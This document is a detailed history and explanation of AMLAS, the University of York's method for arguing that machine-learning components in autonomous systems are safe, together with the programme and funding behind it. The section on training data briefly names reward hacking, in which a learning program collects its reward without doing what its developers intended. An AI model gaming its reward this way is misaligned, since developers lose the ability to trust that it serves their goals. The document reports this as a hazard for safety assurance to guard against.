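# How the AMLAS Method for Assuring Machine Learning Grew out of the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme

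## What AMLAS is, and the ideas needed to follow its history

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a published method for arguing that a system component that contains a trained machine-learning (ML) model is safe enough to use. It is intended for safety engineers and ML developers working on systems such as driverless cars and diagnostic tools, where a wrong output can injure someone. Six researchers at the University of York wrote it: Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. Version 1, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, appeared in February 2021 and is about sixty pages long. The work was part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), funded by the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university.

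The AMLAS guidance is dated February 2021, and the University of York announced it on the 4th of that month. A later web page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives the launch date as 2022. In the university's announcement, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), Hawkins said there had been no "clear and detailed assurance process" to run alongside ML development and generate the evidence for safety. Assurance here means justified confidence that a system or component has a stated property, in this case safety.

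The method consists of a set of templates for safety arguments and a process that produces the content for them. Understanding both requires some ideas from safety engineering and machine learning.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular operating environment. Hawkins and colleagues take this definition from a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence standard. The application and environment matter because a cancer-screening tool may be acceptably safe if a clinician checks every output, but may not be if nobody does. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the same six researchers' journal account of the method, notes that regulations and standards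 for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases.

An argument of this kind can run to many pages, and in prose it is hard to see which claim depends on which evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements, each with its own shape, and includes small samples of these elements that one can assemble into an argument.

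Suppose engineers want to show that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. That claim is the top goal, and it goes in a rectangle. A parallelogram beneath it holds the strategy, which describes briefly how the claims below support the claim above. In this example, the strategy is to argue that the design eliminates every hazard. A context element to one side lists the hazards that the engineers have identified. Further goals sit below the strategy, one for each hazard, such as "the design eliminates hazard H1". Each of these goals leads to a circle, called a solution in GSN, which contains a reference to evidence. For H1 the evidence might be a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could cause the hazard.

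Two more shapes are ovals. An oval marked A records an assumption, which in this argument is that the engineers have found all the credible hazards. An oval marked J records a justification, a reason why the engineers stated a claim or chose a strategy as they did. Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads connect it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The lines must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

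The assumption is the weakest part of this example. If there is a third hazard that nobody thought of, the conclusion could be wrong even if the fault trees are flawless. An assumption attached to a goal or strategy also applies to the whole argument beneath it, so a false one can undermine claims far below the point where it is attached. GSN does little more than make such a weakness easier to find. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says explicitly that the notation only documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true.

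### Patterns and instantiation

Safety cases for similar systems tend to have similar structures, and engineers reuse them. This saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues point out that it can also be dangerous, because an argument that was sound for one system may be wrong for the next. The usual remedy is an argument pattern, a reusable template drawn in GSN. It keeps the structure of an argument and leaves blanks, in curly brackets, for details that depend on the particular system. Engineers instantiate the pattern by filling in those blanks.

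The top claim of the first AMLAS pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For a car that has to recognise road signs, Paterson and colleagues fill the blank with "The object detection component". Four context elements are attached to the claim, with blanks for the operating environment, the system and its architecture, the component, and the safety requirements allocated to it. The architecture blank might hold the title and number of a report. The pattern also includes the assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified the right requirements for the component. The strategy below the claim divides the argument between the component's development and its deployment.

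Filling the blanks therefore takes more than wording, because the architecture report must exist and the tests must have been run before anyone can cite them. Hawkins and colleagues give a letter to every artefact (any document, data set, model or result that the process uses or produces), so that a reader can trace a box in the argument to the activity that produced its contents. At a few places in the patterns, a black square marks an assurance claim point, where a separate argument must show why a reader should trust that element. Somebody could still fill every blank with poor material. A pattern can show where the test results belong, but the engineers and their reviewers must judge whether the tests were hard enough.

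### How developers make a supervised model

Version 1 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers start from examples that come with the right answers. The examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as one frame from a car's camera, and each y is its label, such as "stop sign". Developers assume that some unknown function f generated the labels, so that y = f(x), and try to find a function h that approximates f. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels, three colour values each), and no programmer could write a rule that turns those numbers into "stop sign" or "no stop sign" in all weathers.

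Instead, developers choose a general form for h, often a neural network, with many adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far the outputs of h are from the correct labels. Training automatically adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The result, h with its trained weights, is the ML model. A model can have a small loss on the training examples but do badly on anything new, because it fits the peculiarities and noise of those examples too closely. Developers call this overfitting. They want generalisation, which is good performance on inputs that were not used in training.

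Developers first collect data samples, preprocess them (for instance, by labelling images or filling in missing values), and augment them with altered or simulated samples where real ones are too dangerous or expensive to obtain. Hawkins and colleagues require three separate data sets. The development team uses development data to train and tune the model, and internal test data to check candidate models on samples it did not use to create them. It uses verification data only once it considers a model fit for release.

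The developers must not see the verification data. If they knew which samples a model would be tested on, they could keep trying models until one got those samples right, and that model might still fail on other cases of the same kind. The people who gather verification data also have a different task, which is to look for realistic situations in which the model might fail. Their data set can therefore contain far more fog and half-hidden signs than an ordinary drive would. Paterson and colleagues add that verification data, unlike development data, need not be balanced or complete.

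After verification, engineers deploy the model by installing it on the hardware that will run it and connecting it to sensors and the rest of the system. This can change the model. In the road-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights at lower precision, so the engineers have to rerun verification activities on that computer.

In conventional software development, engineers write a detailed specification, programmers implement it, and safety reviewers can check the program against it. In supervised learning, a data set largely replaces that specification, and the finished model's behaviour depends on what the data happen to contain. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Such a model can be less reliable for women even if its code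 contains no errors. Correcting a fault is also indirect. If a model fails more often on pictures taken in bright sunlight, there is no line of code to edit, and the sensible response may be to collect more sunlit pictures and train it again. Rare cases, such as a child stepping out in front of a fast car, are the difficult ones for safety because ordinary data sets contain so few accidents and near-accidents.

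### Model, component and system

AMLAS depends on the distinction between an ML model, an ML component and a system. The model is the trained mathematical object. The component is the model together with the hardware and software it runs on. The system is the whole that contains the component, such as a car with its cameras, object detector, route planner and brakes, or a screening service with its scanners and clinicians.

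Safety requirements are first set for the whole system, because only the system can cause physical harm. In the road-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, a car must stop at stop signs. Engineers use the car's speed, its braking performance and the number of frames its camera supplies to work out what the object detector must achieve. It must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must also report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames, because a car that brakes unnecessarily could be hit from behind, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These are system safety requirements allocated to the ML component, and they would be the same if the detector used no machine learning.

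A model, however, takes pixels as input, not metres or braking distances. The engineers therefore restate the three demands as an ML safety requirement that they can train and test a model against. The requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that combines how many of the real objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. A second requirement is that the model must maintain this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

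Restating the requirements as one combined score loses information, because the score can stay above 0.90 while missed signs increase and false alarms fall, and those two errors endanger different people. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value can rarely define a threshold for safety, and they ask for a justification that a model which meets the score also meets the three original requirements. Most of the difficulty in this teaching example is in providing that justification.

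### The six stages

The process takes as its input the safety requirements from the hazard and risk analysis of the whole system, and divides the work on the component into six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall to the ML component, and set down the top claim of its safety case.
2. Safety requirements: they turn those into ML safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and check that the new wording preserves the intent of the old.
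3. Data management: they specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, assemble the three data sets, and check them against the specification.
4. Model learning: developers train candidate models, try them on the internal test data, choose one, and keep a log of their reasons.
5. Model verification: people sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against each ML safety requirement, by tests on the verification data, by mathematical proof, or by both.
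6. Model deployment: engineers integrate the model into the system, test it there in realistic scenarios, and arrange for monitoring while it is in service.

Each stage has its own argument pattern and ends by instantiating that pattern with the artefacts the stage has produced. The six instantiated arguments together form the safety case for the ML component. If verification fails, the team may go back to train another model, gather different data or reconsider the requirements, so the order of the stages is not strict.

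### The limits of version 1

Hawkins and colleagues offered the document "as guidance only" and accepted no responsibility for losses from its use. Following AMLAS is voluntary, but the text marks required elements with the word "shall", as a standard would, so a team that says it has followed the method has taken on definite obligations. Hawkins and colleagues told readers to use it with existing standards for safety-critical systems, since the requirements that enter stage 1, including the level of acceptable risk, have to come from elsewhere. The method was also largely untried at publication. Its examples were illustrations, and they planned to validate the process on case studies in the following months. By 2025 there were published applications to an emergency braking system, a satellite-based wildfire alert and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, but Paterson and colleagues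 were still evaluating the method and considered the choice of precise metrics for ML safety requirements one of the open questions.

The other limit is the kind of learning. Version 1 has "a primary focus on off-line supervised learning", where off-line means that training ends before the model goes into service. Its developers chose this focus because this was the main use of ML in autonomous systems at the time, particularly for classification. They thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, might benefit from parts of the guidance, chiefly those on safety requirements and data. People have extended the method to reinforcement learning, which the sepsis tool uses, but in 2025 the developers still described supervised learning as its main concern and excluded generative systems such as large language models from its primary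 scope.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, using the example of a delivery vehicle finding its way to a goal. The adaptation helps show why AMLAS does not automatically extend to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the data set exists before training starts, so stage 3 can come before stage 4. In reinforcement learning, the developers write the reward function in stage 4, and that function influences which situations the program explores. It therefore also influences the properties of the data, which stage 3 was supposed to have settled.

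## The Lloyd's Register Foundation review and the programme it paid for

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity founded in 2012, provided most of the money behind AMLAS. It owns Lloyd's Register Group, a far older company that provides independent assurance and expert advice to operators of expensive, high-risk assets, mainly in energy, shipping and transport. The company's profits supply part of the Foundation's income (University of York, 2017). The Foundation aims to secure high technical standards for the safety of life and property at sea, on land and in the air, and to advance public education in engineering.

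The Foundation's purpose is too broad to give much guidance on which grants to make, so it commissions foresight reviews to help it choose. The fifth was the *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). The Foundation wanted to know what robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), from driverless vehicles to care robots, could do for safety, and to find "white spaces", areas where its support could make a difference. The subject was also close to the company's own business, because the review suggested that assets with built-in robots might one day certify themselves during normal operation, which would change how the assurance industry works.

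Five principal authors, including David Lane of Heriot-Watt University, planned the review in January 2016. That March they held a two-day workshop in London with engineers, lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and officials, and ran an online consultation alongside it. They published the review in October. No York researcher appears among the authors or on the workshop panel, so there is no sign that York shaped the review that later supported York's funding.

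### What the 2016 review found

Lane and his co-authors were optimistic that robots could improve safety. In the North Sea, for example, remotely operated vehicles had largely replaced the divers who maintained oil platforms in the 1970s, and deaths and injuries had fallen. But a robot that inspects a pressure vessel must also be reliable. If engineers cannot assure the robot to the same level as the vessel, the robot limits the assurance of the whole system.

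The most serious gap concerned machines that learn. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, certification typically depends on a specification that testers can check a system against. A system that goes on learning in service could pass every test and then learn something that makes it unsafe. One remedy is to switch off learning before the tests and leave it off in service. Lane and his co-authors thought this gave up some of the technology's potential. They also saw a difficulty in unpredictable environments, where a machine will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. They offered no solution and called for a more detailed investigation.

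AMLAS version 1 focuses on off-line learning, so it adopts the remedy that the review considered costly, which is to switch off the learning. There is still a great deal to assure, because a fixed model also has no written specification to check it against. The review covered the off-line case in only a few sentences.

The review found other gaps in design and regulation. It described as a myth the idea that a human operator can safely take control at a moment's notice, because someone who has not been paying attention cannot absorb the situation in time. It warned that law tends to fall behind technology, and suggested that regulators would do better to regulate applications, such as medicine or shipping, than the technology itself. According to the review, testing the whole system was still regarded as the only way to validate one of these machines.

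The recommendations fell under four headings: openness and sharing; assurance and certification; security and resilience; and public trust, understanding and skills. Most concerned assurance, because the authors saw a gap there. They suggested open data sets, closer work with cybersecurity researchers, and a small study of self-certifying assets, but did not propose a single large programme at one university. They expected "assurance processes for learning systems" to emerge in five to ten years, between late 2021 and 2026. AMLAS came out a few months before that period began.

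### The contract and the launch

The Foundation and the University of York announced a £12 million partnership on 9 November 2017. The Foundation pledged £10 million and the University £2 million for a programme that would start in January 2018 and be funded for an initial five years. John McDermid, a York professor of software safety engineering, would lead it. The announcement cites York's 30 years of research and training in the field but mentions no competition for the grant.

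Tim Kelly, a York professor in the programme's team, gave more detail on the contract in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, a set of slides from September 2018. He described York's contribution as about £2 million "for management and leadership". He also wrote that the programme was a response to the Foundation's review and that other organisations were meant to carry out significant parts of the programme.

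York's accounts of the review became more strongly worded over time. The 2017 announcement described assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to gaining the benefits of RAS. By July 2018, McDermid was calling them "the biggest obstacle" in the University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018). The review had not ranked the obstacles, which also included investors' reluctance, public mistrust and a shortage of skilled people.

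The programme formally launched in York on 5 July 2018, six months after work began. The University of York's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018) reports that McDermid opened a call at the event for up to ten more projects, with awards of £100,000 to £500,000 each.

### Research at York, trials elsewhere

Kelly divided the work into four strands: support for real-world trials, more fundamental research, education and training, and help for the international community. All four were to contribute to or draw on the Body of Knowledge, the programme's public collection of guidance.

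The trials were called demonstrator projects. Each took a prototype or a system in real use and studied how to assure it or regulate it. By September 2018 the programme had agreed the first five and was finalising the contracts:

- Bristol Robotics led a project on assistive robots in healthcare.
- Volvo Construction Equipment, in Sweden, was the industrial lead for a project on construction machines that work together.
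- Machining Centres Europe, in Italy, led one on collaborative robots in flexible manufacturing.
- A project at a Derby hospital's intensive care unit looked at autonomous systems for managing patients' medication.
- Adelard, a safety consultancy, led work on autonomous road vehicles that involved vehicles in Japan. This project, TIGARS, produced argument templates of its own.

Applicants to the July 2018 call could come from anywhere in the world, but they had to start from existing work and produce something fit for trials. They also had to propose ways to assure or regulate the technology, involve regulators, and generate results useful in other domains. The University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019) names five further projects. One, at the Australian National University, aimed to develop a safety rating for robots, modelled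 on the crash-test ratings of new cars. Another, shared between Virginia, Carnegie Mellon and York, studied how an automated car can safely return control to its driver, the problem Lane and his co-authors had raised in 2016. This second round was worth more than £1.2 million and, by the University's count, brought the programme's total investment to almost £3 million.

In 2018 the team was still working out what a master's-level course should contain and had begun with awareness sessions for senior staff. For the wider community, York joined a European training network with Fraunhofer in Kaiserslautern, LAAS in Toulouse and KU Leuven, in which every student had supervisors at two institutions. Kelly listed "Assurance Case Arguments for Machine Learning" among the network's research posts, so the subject of AMLAS was already a planned research topic more than two years before AMLAS was published.

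At this stage, the fundamental research at York focused on different kinds of learning from the one AMLAS would later cover. Kelly's slides describe work on the assurance of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, with results that the team would later generalise to other technologies. They also mention "dynamic assurance" for systems that learn in operation, which traditional safety processes could not handle. Version 1 of AMLAS instead covered off-line supervised learning.

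### Critical barriers to assurance and regulation

The programme used a list of critical barriers to assurance and regulation, or C-BARs, to decide which problems the demonstrators should work on. The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* defines a C-BAR as a problem that people must solve for a particular system or domain to avoid certain risks. One risk is that a safe system stays out of use and its benefits are lost. Another is that an unsafe system goes into use because clear evidence about its operation is lacking. The others are slow adoption of safe technology, a lack of progress in one domain, and enough accidents to cause a backlash.

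The definition treats both excessive caution and excessive haste as failures. A hospital that rejects a sound diagnostic tool because nobody can show that it is safe has met a C-BAR, and so has one that buys a dangerous tool. This fits the Foundation's hope that robots would prevent accidents, and it means that an assurance method must both expose weak systems and allow good ones to be used.

Kelly's version of the list has fourteen entries. Some, such as adaptation and handover, match problems in the 2016 review. "Training and Testing AI" is a separate entry from "Adaptation", which the University explains as how to assure systems that change their behaviour in operation. This separation helped make room for a method about training and testing a model that then stays fixed. The slide gives only the names of the barriers, and "Verification", "Validation" and "Monitoring" also cover parts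 of what AMLAS does, so it would go too far to call AMLAS a direct answer to "Training and Testing AI".

### The six authors in 2018

One of Kelly's slides shows the eighteen members of the programme team, including all six AMLAS authors. They were therefore in the programme about 29 months before the method appeared, but the slide does not show that they were working on a common project or planning one.

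The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team* gives the backgrounds of five of the six, which were well suited to a method that joins safety engineering to machine learning. Hawkins had been a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. Habli had worked with Rolls-Royce and the National Health Service on safety assurance. Calinescu, one of the programme's technical leads, specialises in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove properties of a system. Paterson had spent years in commercial software before returning to university in 2014, and now works on autonomous systems that must act under uncertainty. Jia works on AI that supports clinical decisions, including sepsis treatment.

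### How far the funding shaped the method

AMLAS is not written for any one industry, and the programme's terms favoured a general method. Demonstrators had to produce results relevant to different domains, and McDermid said in 2019 that the challenge was "cross-domain, cross-technology and cross-application". A charity concerned with safety at sea, on land and in the air would also have had little reason to pay for a method that worked only for cars. Still, it is an inference that the funding made AMLAS more general. In February 2018, a month after the programme began, McDermid and Daffey argued in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence and its role in Autonomy* that many of the safety issues do not depend on the application, though they set aspects such as compliance with standards apart. McDermid, the programme's director, evidently held this view from the start, and may have brought it to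 the contract rather than taken it from there.

The programme also had a policy of free publication. In 2019 the University promised a "freely accessible" Body of Knowledge for anyone developing autonomous technologies, and the University of York's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists freely accessible guidance among the programme's main activities. This policy suits a funder whose charitable purposes include public education, but the 2017 and 2018 announcements do not mention free publication as a condition of the grant, so it is unclear whether the Foundation required it.

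The "bottom up" approach is harder to find in AMLAS. Kelly used the phrase when mentioning the programme's strong focus on demonstrators, which suggests that general guidance was meant to grow out of particular projects. AMLAS, however, came from the research strand at York. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Foundational research pillars* describes it as the first guidance published from that research, with Hawkins and Habli as lead researchers. Its authors published version 1 before validating it on case studies. York staff did take part in some demonstrators, and lessons from them may have reached the authors informally. Judging by the published record, though, the demonstrators shaped the programme as a whole more than they shaped AMLAS, its best-known method.

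### From the programme to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

The programme ran until 2023, a year longer than its initial term. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists 26 demonstrators, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* values the demonstrators at over £5.5 million, equal to nearly half of the programme's £12 million budget, although the figure may include money from partners. The University also credits the demonstrators with changes to regulation and policy, which would be better evidence of an effect on safety than these measures of activity, but its summary does not say which rules changed.

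The programme's successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, another partnership between the Foundation and the University. Its launch announcement is dated 3 April 2024. According to the University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*, the Centre's research priorities are assurance after deployment, human-centred autonomy and informed governance, and it publishes its guidance free of charge. The partnership is worth £10 million, but probably not all of that is new money from the Foundation. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a single grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If £10 million of that grant paid for the original programme, about £3.9 million would be left for the Centre, and the rest of the £10 million partnership would have to be funded from elsewhere.

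The Centre now maintains AMLAS and was still active in autumn 2026. In September, Awan (2026) reported in *Keysight and University of York partner on AI safety validation for SDVs* that the Centre had begun a research collaboration with Keysight Technologies on the safe use of AI in software-defined vehicles. McDermid is the Centre's director and Habli is its research director. Hawkins, Paterson, Calinescu and Jia are also on the staff, so at least five of the six people who wrote AMLAS work there.

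## The Body of Knowledge and its entries on machine learning

John McDermid introduced the Body of Knowledge, which he first called a "framework", in June 2018, a month before the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) formally launched. It was to be a curated reference for developers, regulators and others, and he organised it by problems, principles and practices. In *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020), the programme called the collection "the central pillar to all elements of our work" and intended it to complement the standards that other bodies were developing.

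McDermid also said that the Body of Knowledge would guide people in making safety cases but was not itself one. A safety case concerns one system in one environment, so a general reference can at most tell engineers what the case has to cover and how they might gather the evidence. How much of AMLAS was new in 2021 depends partly on how much of this guidance the entries on machine learning already gave.

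### Sense, understand, decide, act

The structure is based on a simple model in which an autonomous machine senses, understands, decides and acts, which the programme shortens to SUDA. In the road-sign example, the camera senses the scene. The object detector handles the understanding step by detecting a stop sign in a frame and locating it. The route planner decides to stop, and the brakes act on that decision.

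A failure in any of the four functions can injure someone, but the remedies differ. Even a perfect detector cannot find a sign if dirt on the lens hides it, but cleaning the lens will not help a detector that cannot recognise a sign half covered by leaves. With the model, engineers can set requirements for each function and check them separately. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge*, the index to the collection, therefore has separate entries on verifying the requirements for sensing, understanding and deciding.

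The model also fits the programme's view of autonomy. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control", meaning decisions that people might otherwise have taken and that require intelligence and an understanding of the situation. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is merely automatic. The programme accepted that this boundary is not sharp and did not want it to restrict the guidance. It also used "decision" rather loosely, since one of its examples is categorising an object as a person and not a lamp-post, which would count as understanding in the SUDA model.

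None of the four functions depends on a particular technology, so engineers can specify what the understanding function must achieve before anyone chooses to build it with a neural network. Hawkins and colleagues make the same separation in the first stage of AMLAS, where the component's safety requirements must be independent of any ML technology or metric.

### Four areas, broken into objectives

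The programme's review of 2018 set out a structure with four areas, each broken into assurance objectives, which are short statements of what developers have to achieve. The areas, with some of the topics in the index, are:

1. Defining the required behaviour: identifying hazards, describing the operating environment, considering how people and machines interact, and judging how security affects safety.
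2. Implementing a system that provides this behaviour: verifying the whole system, using machine learning, using simulation, explaining the system's outputs, and handling change during operation.
3. Understanding and controlling deviations from the required behaviour: identifying what might go wrong in operation and mitigating it.
4. Gaining approval for operation: finding out which rules and regulations apply and what they require.

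An entry typically gives an assurance objective and a contextual description, followed by practical guidance or a note of what the guidance will discuss. Because a note could stand in for the guidance, the programme was able to publish objectives long before anyone had written instructions for meeting them. The index lists a description of the sections from April 2019 and the full structure from July 2019. The first practical guidance followed on 8 April 2020, 22 months after McDermid's introduction.

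### Entry 2.3 and its three parts

Machine learning is covered in the second area, as entry 2.3. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* states that the objective is to "provide a ML implementation that meets the defined safety requirements". The safety requirements are therefore set outside the entry, before engineers reach it. The programme expected to find ML mainly in the understanding and deciding functions, and it said engineers should consider what neural networks, Bayesian networks and reinforcement learning imply for assurance.

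The work has three sub-objectives. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* calls for data that represent the system's operating environment and cover all its operating scenarios. It also calls for developers to guard against overfitting by showing that performance on test data is not much worse than on training data. The programme also raised some dangers of reinforcement learning here, including reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to collect its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

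The objective of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process* is a learning approach that suits the safety requirements. This depends on the developers' choice of model type and parameters, and on whether the model learns off-line or continues to learn in service. Developers must also account for uncertainty in the outputs, such as the confidence level of a classification.

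The third part is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. Engineers must show that the learned model will satisfy its safety requirements throughout operation, either by running it on test data or by analysing it without running it. No sample may appear in both the test data and the data used for learning. Evidence from analysis is harder to obtain when the model is opaque.

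These objectives cover more kinds of learning than AMLAS does, though AMLAS is more detailed. Entry 2.3 includes reinforcement learning and learning in service, which are both outside the main focus of AMLAS version 1.

### The machine learning workflow

A figure beside the entry shows the machine learning workflow, which starts from requirements and passes through data management, model learning and model verification, the same three activities that the sub-objectives cover. The practical guidance explains the stages. In *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson use "workflow" for the three stages that produce a model and "lifecycle" for those three plus model deployment. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl, the UK government's defence science laboratory, and the other two belonged to the York programme.

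Data management produces two data sets. The developers use the first to train the model and to check it repeatedly as training proceeds. The second is for verification, and an independent team can use it. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, want the data to have four properties:

- Relevant data match the intended use. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
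- Complete data contain suitable combinations of features across the conditions the system will meet. A set of animal pictures fails this test if each species always appears against the same background, because a model could learn the background instead of the animal.
- Balanced data have suitable proportions of each feature, such as enough samples in each class.
- Accurate data are free of serious faults in measurement and labelling.

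In the guidance, balance is a property of the data set alone, while completeness depends on how the data set compares with the world in which the system will operate.

In *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for four more properties, this time in the model, which should be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable. A performant model scores well on suitable measures, and a robust one continues to do well when conditions differ from those in the training data, for instance on a flooded road or after a sensor fails. Reusability is less obviously connected with safety. For example, the guidance describes a network trained to recognise faces, parts of which might also help to detect a tired operator. Reusing those parts saves computation, but a safety engineer would still have to show that they suit the new task.

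The stages form a loop. When training gives poor results, the developers write a report on the deficit and return to data management for more or better data. When a model fails verification, they return either to data management or to model learning. The verification data may include samples chosen for a particular test that would be unsuitable for training.

On deployment, Ashmore and colleagues think it is typically unreasonable to expect an ML model to be as reliable as a conventional component, so the rest of the system has to tolerate an occasional incorrect output. They suggest monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, and the surrounding environment. They also note that the same model may be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another, so a good verification result for one product does not show that the model is fit for another.

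### How the entries compare with the AMLAS stages

| AMLAS stage | Counterpart in entry 2.3 |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | None: the entry takes the allocated safety requirements as its input |
| 2. Safety requirements | No sub-objective; requirements are the starting point of the workflow figure |
| 3. Data management | 2.3.1, sufficiency of training data |
| 4. Model learning | 2.3.2, sufficiency of the learning process |
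| 5. Model verification | 2.3.3, verification of the learned model |
| 6. Model deployment | No sub-objective; a fourth stage in the practical guidance |

The middle stages of AMLAS thus already existed in outline, including their names in the workflow. AMLAS uses the same four properties of data in stage 3.

The largest gap in the machine learning entries is their coverage of AMLAS's two requirements stages. Parts of stage 1 have counterparts elsewhere in the Body of Knowledge, in the entries on hazards, operating environments and requirements for sensing and understanding, but engineers would have had to connect these to ML themselves. The Body of Knowledge covers less of stage 2. In the practical guidance, Ashmore and colleagues mention a "requirement encoding activity" that supplies the performance criteria for verification, but they do not explain how to carry it out. AMLAS moves this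 work ahead of data collection and adds a separate activity in which engineers validate the new requirements against the original ones.

This change gives a team another option after a failed test. The earlier guidance sends developers back to their data or their training. Hawkins and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the ML safety requirements were wrong. A team might find, for example, that the detector cannot reach a required score in heavy fog and that the requirement needs rethinking. Under the older workflow, the team could keep collecting foggy images indefinitely, because that workflow took the requirements as an input and had no stage for revising them.

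AMLAS also splits the developers' data into development data and internal test data, so there are three sets, including the verification data, instead of two. Under the older guidance, developers could move samples between training and validation from one round to the next, which makes the validation samples less independent of the model. Ashmore and colleagues wanted the verification set to have all four properties, but by 2025 Paterson and the other AMLAS authors no longer thought it had to be balanced or complete. The later view makes better sense for safety, because a deliberate search for failures is bound to unbalance the set.

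### What the reference left for a method to do

A team that followed the guidance on data for its road-sign detector would finish with two data sets and some grounds for thinking they were relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The guidance includes a table of methods for each stage, but its closing steps are general, such as "apply appropriate methods for data collection". The team would have to decide which methods were appropriate and how much evidence was enough. It would also have to work out how a claim about the data supports the claim that the detector finds enough stop signs in time for the car to brake.

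Ashmore and colleagues state that any assurance argument has to consider data explicitly, and they make a similar point about how a model is deployed. However, their instructions for each of the three stages end with a data set, a model or a verification result. AMLAS also covers writing the argument, and six of its 17 activities consist of instantiating an argument pattern.

AMLAS therefore fills the gap that McDermid's introduction had left between a reference work and a safety case. Engineers using it still have to choose their methods and justify the choice, but the patterns give them a fixed place for that justification.

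### Whether one led to the other

There appears to be no published statement that entry 2.3 led to AMLAS, so the case for a connection depends on their similarity and shared authors. Calinescu and Paterson wrote the guidance for the entry with Ashmore and then wrote AMLAS with four colleagues, which makes it unlikely that the close match between the middle stages is a coincidence.

The resemblance does not show that AMLAS drew on the Body of Knowledge, though. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson had also published a survey of the machine learning lifecycle in 2019, and the AMLAS guidance refers readers to it for details of the methods. The stages and properties in AMLAS could have come directly from that survey. The shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. The programme's definitions describe assurance as "justified confidence in a property" and include an entry for assurance case patterns,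 but safety engineers elsewhere used much the same language.

The dates allow for the Body of Knowledge to have influenced AMLAS but do not prove that it did. The guidance for entry 2.3 is undated. It cites nothing later than 2019, and the programme released its first practical guidance in April 2020, so it probably predates AMLAS, which appeared in February 2021. If so, at most ten months separate the two publications, and work on AMLAS may already have begun when the guidance went online. On this evidence, the Body of Knowledge is best read as an earlier account of the same group's thinking, and it may also have been a source for AMLAS.

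### An unfinished collection, now an archive

The Body of Knowledge had 67 areas for consideration, each with a definition and a description, when the programme opened it to readers in April 2020. The York team, the programme's fellows and the demonstrator projects wrote the first guidance, and the programme invited others in the safety community to contribute more.

In March 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's index to the Body of Knowledge linked to guidance for 27 entries, 15 of them on implementation and two on gaining approval. The Centre said these links were only some of the guidance in place. Machine learning was covered comparatively well, with guidance for entry 2.3 and all three of its parts. On verification, readers could choose between the York team's text and contributions from two projects, TIGARS and Safe-SCAD.

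The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements* requires effective mitigations for anything that could make an ML element deviate in operation, if necessary by changing the system's design. In April 2024, after the programme had ended, the entry's space for practical guidance still read "To be determined". The deployment guidance under entry 2.3 partly filled this gap with advice on monitoring and on tolerating errors.

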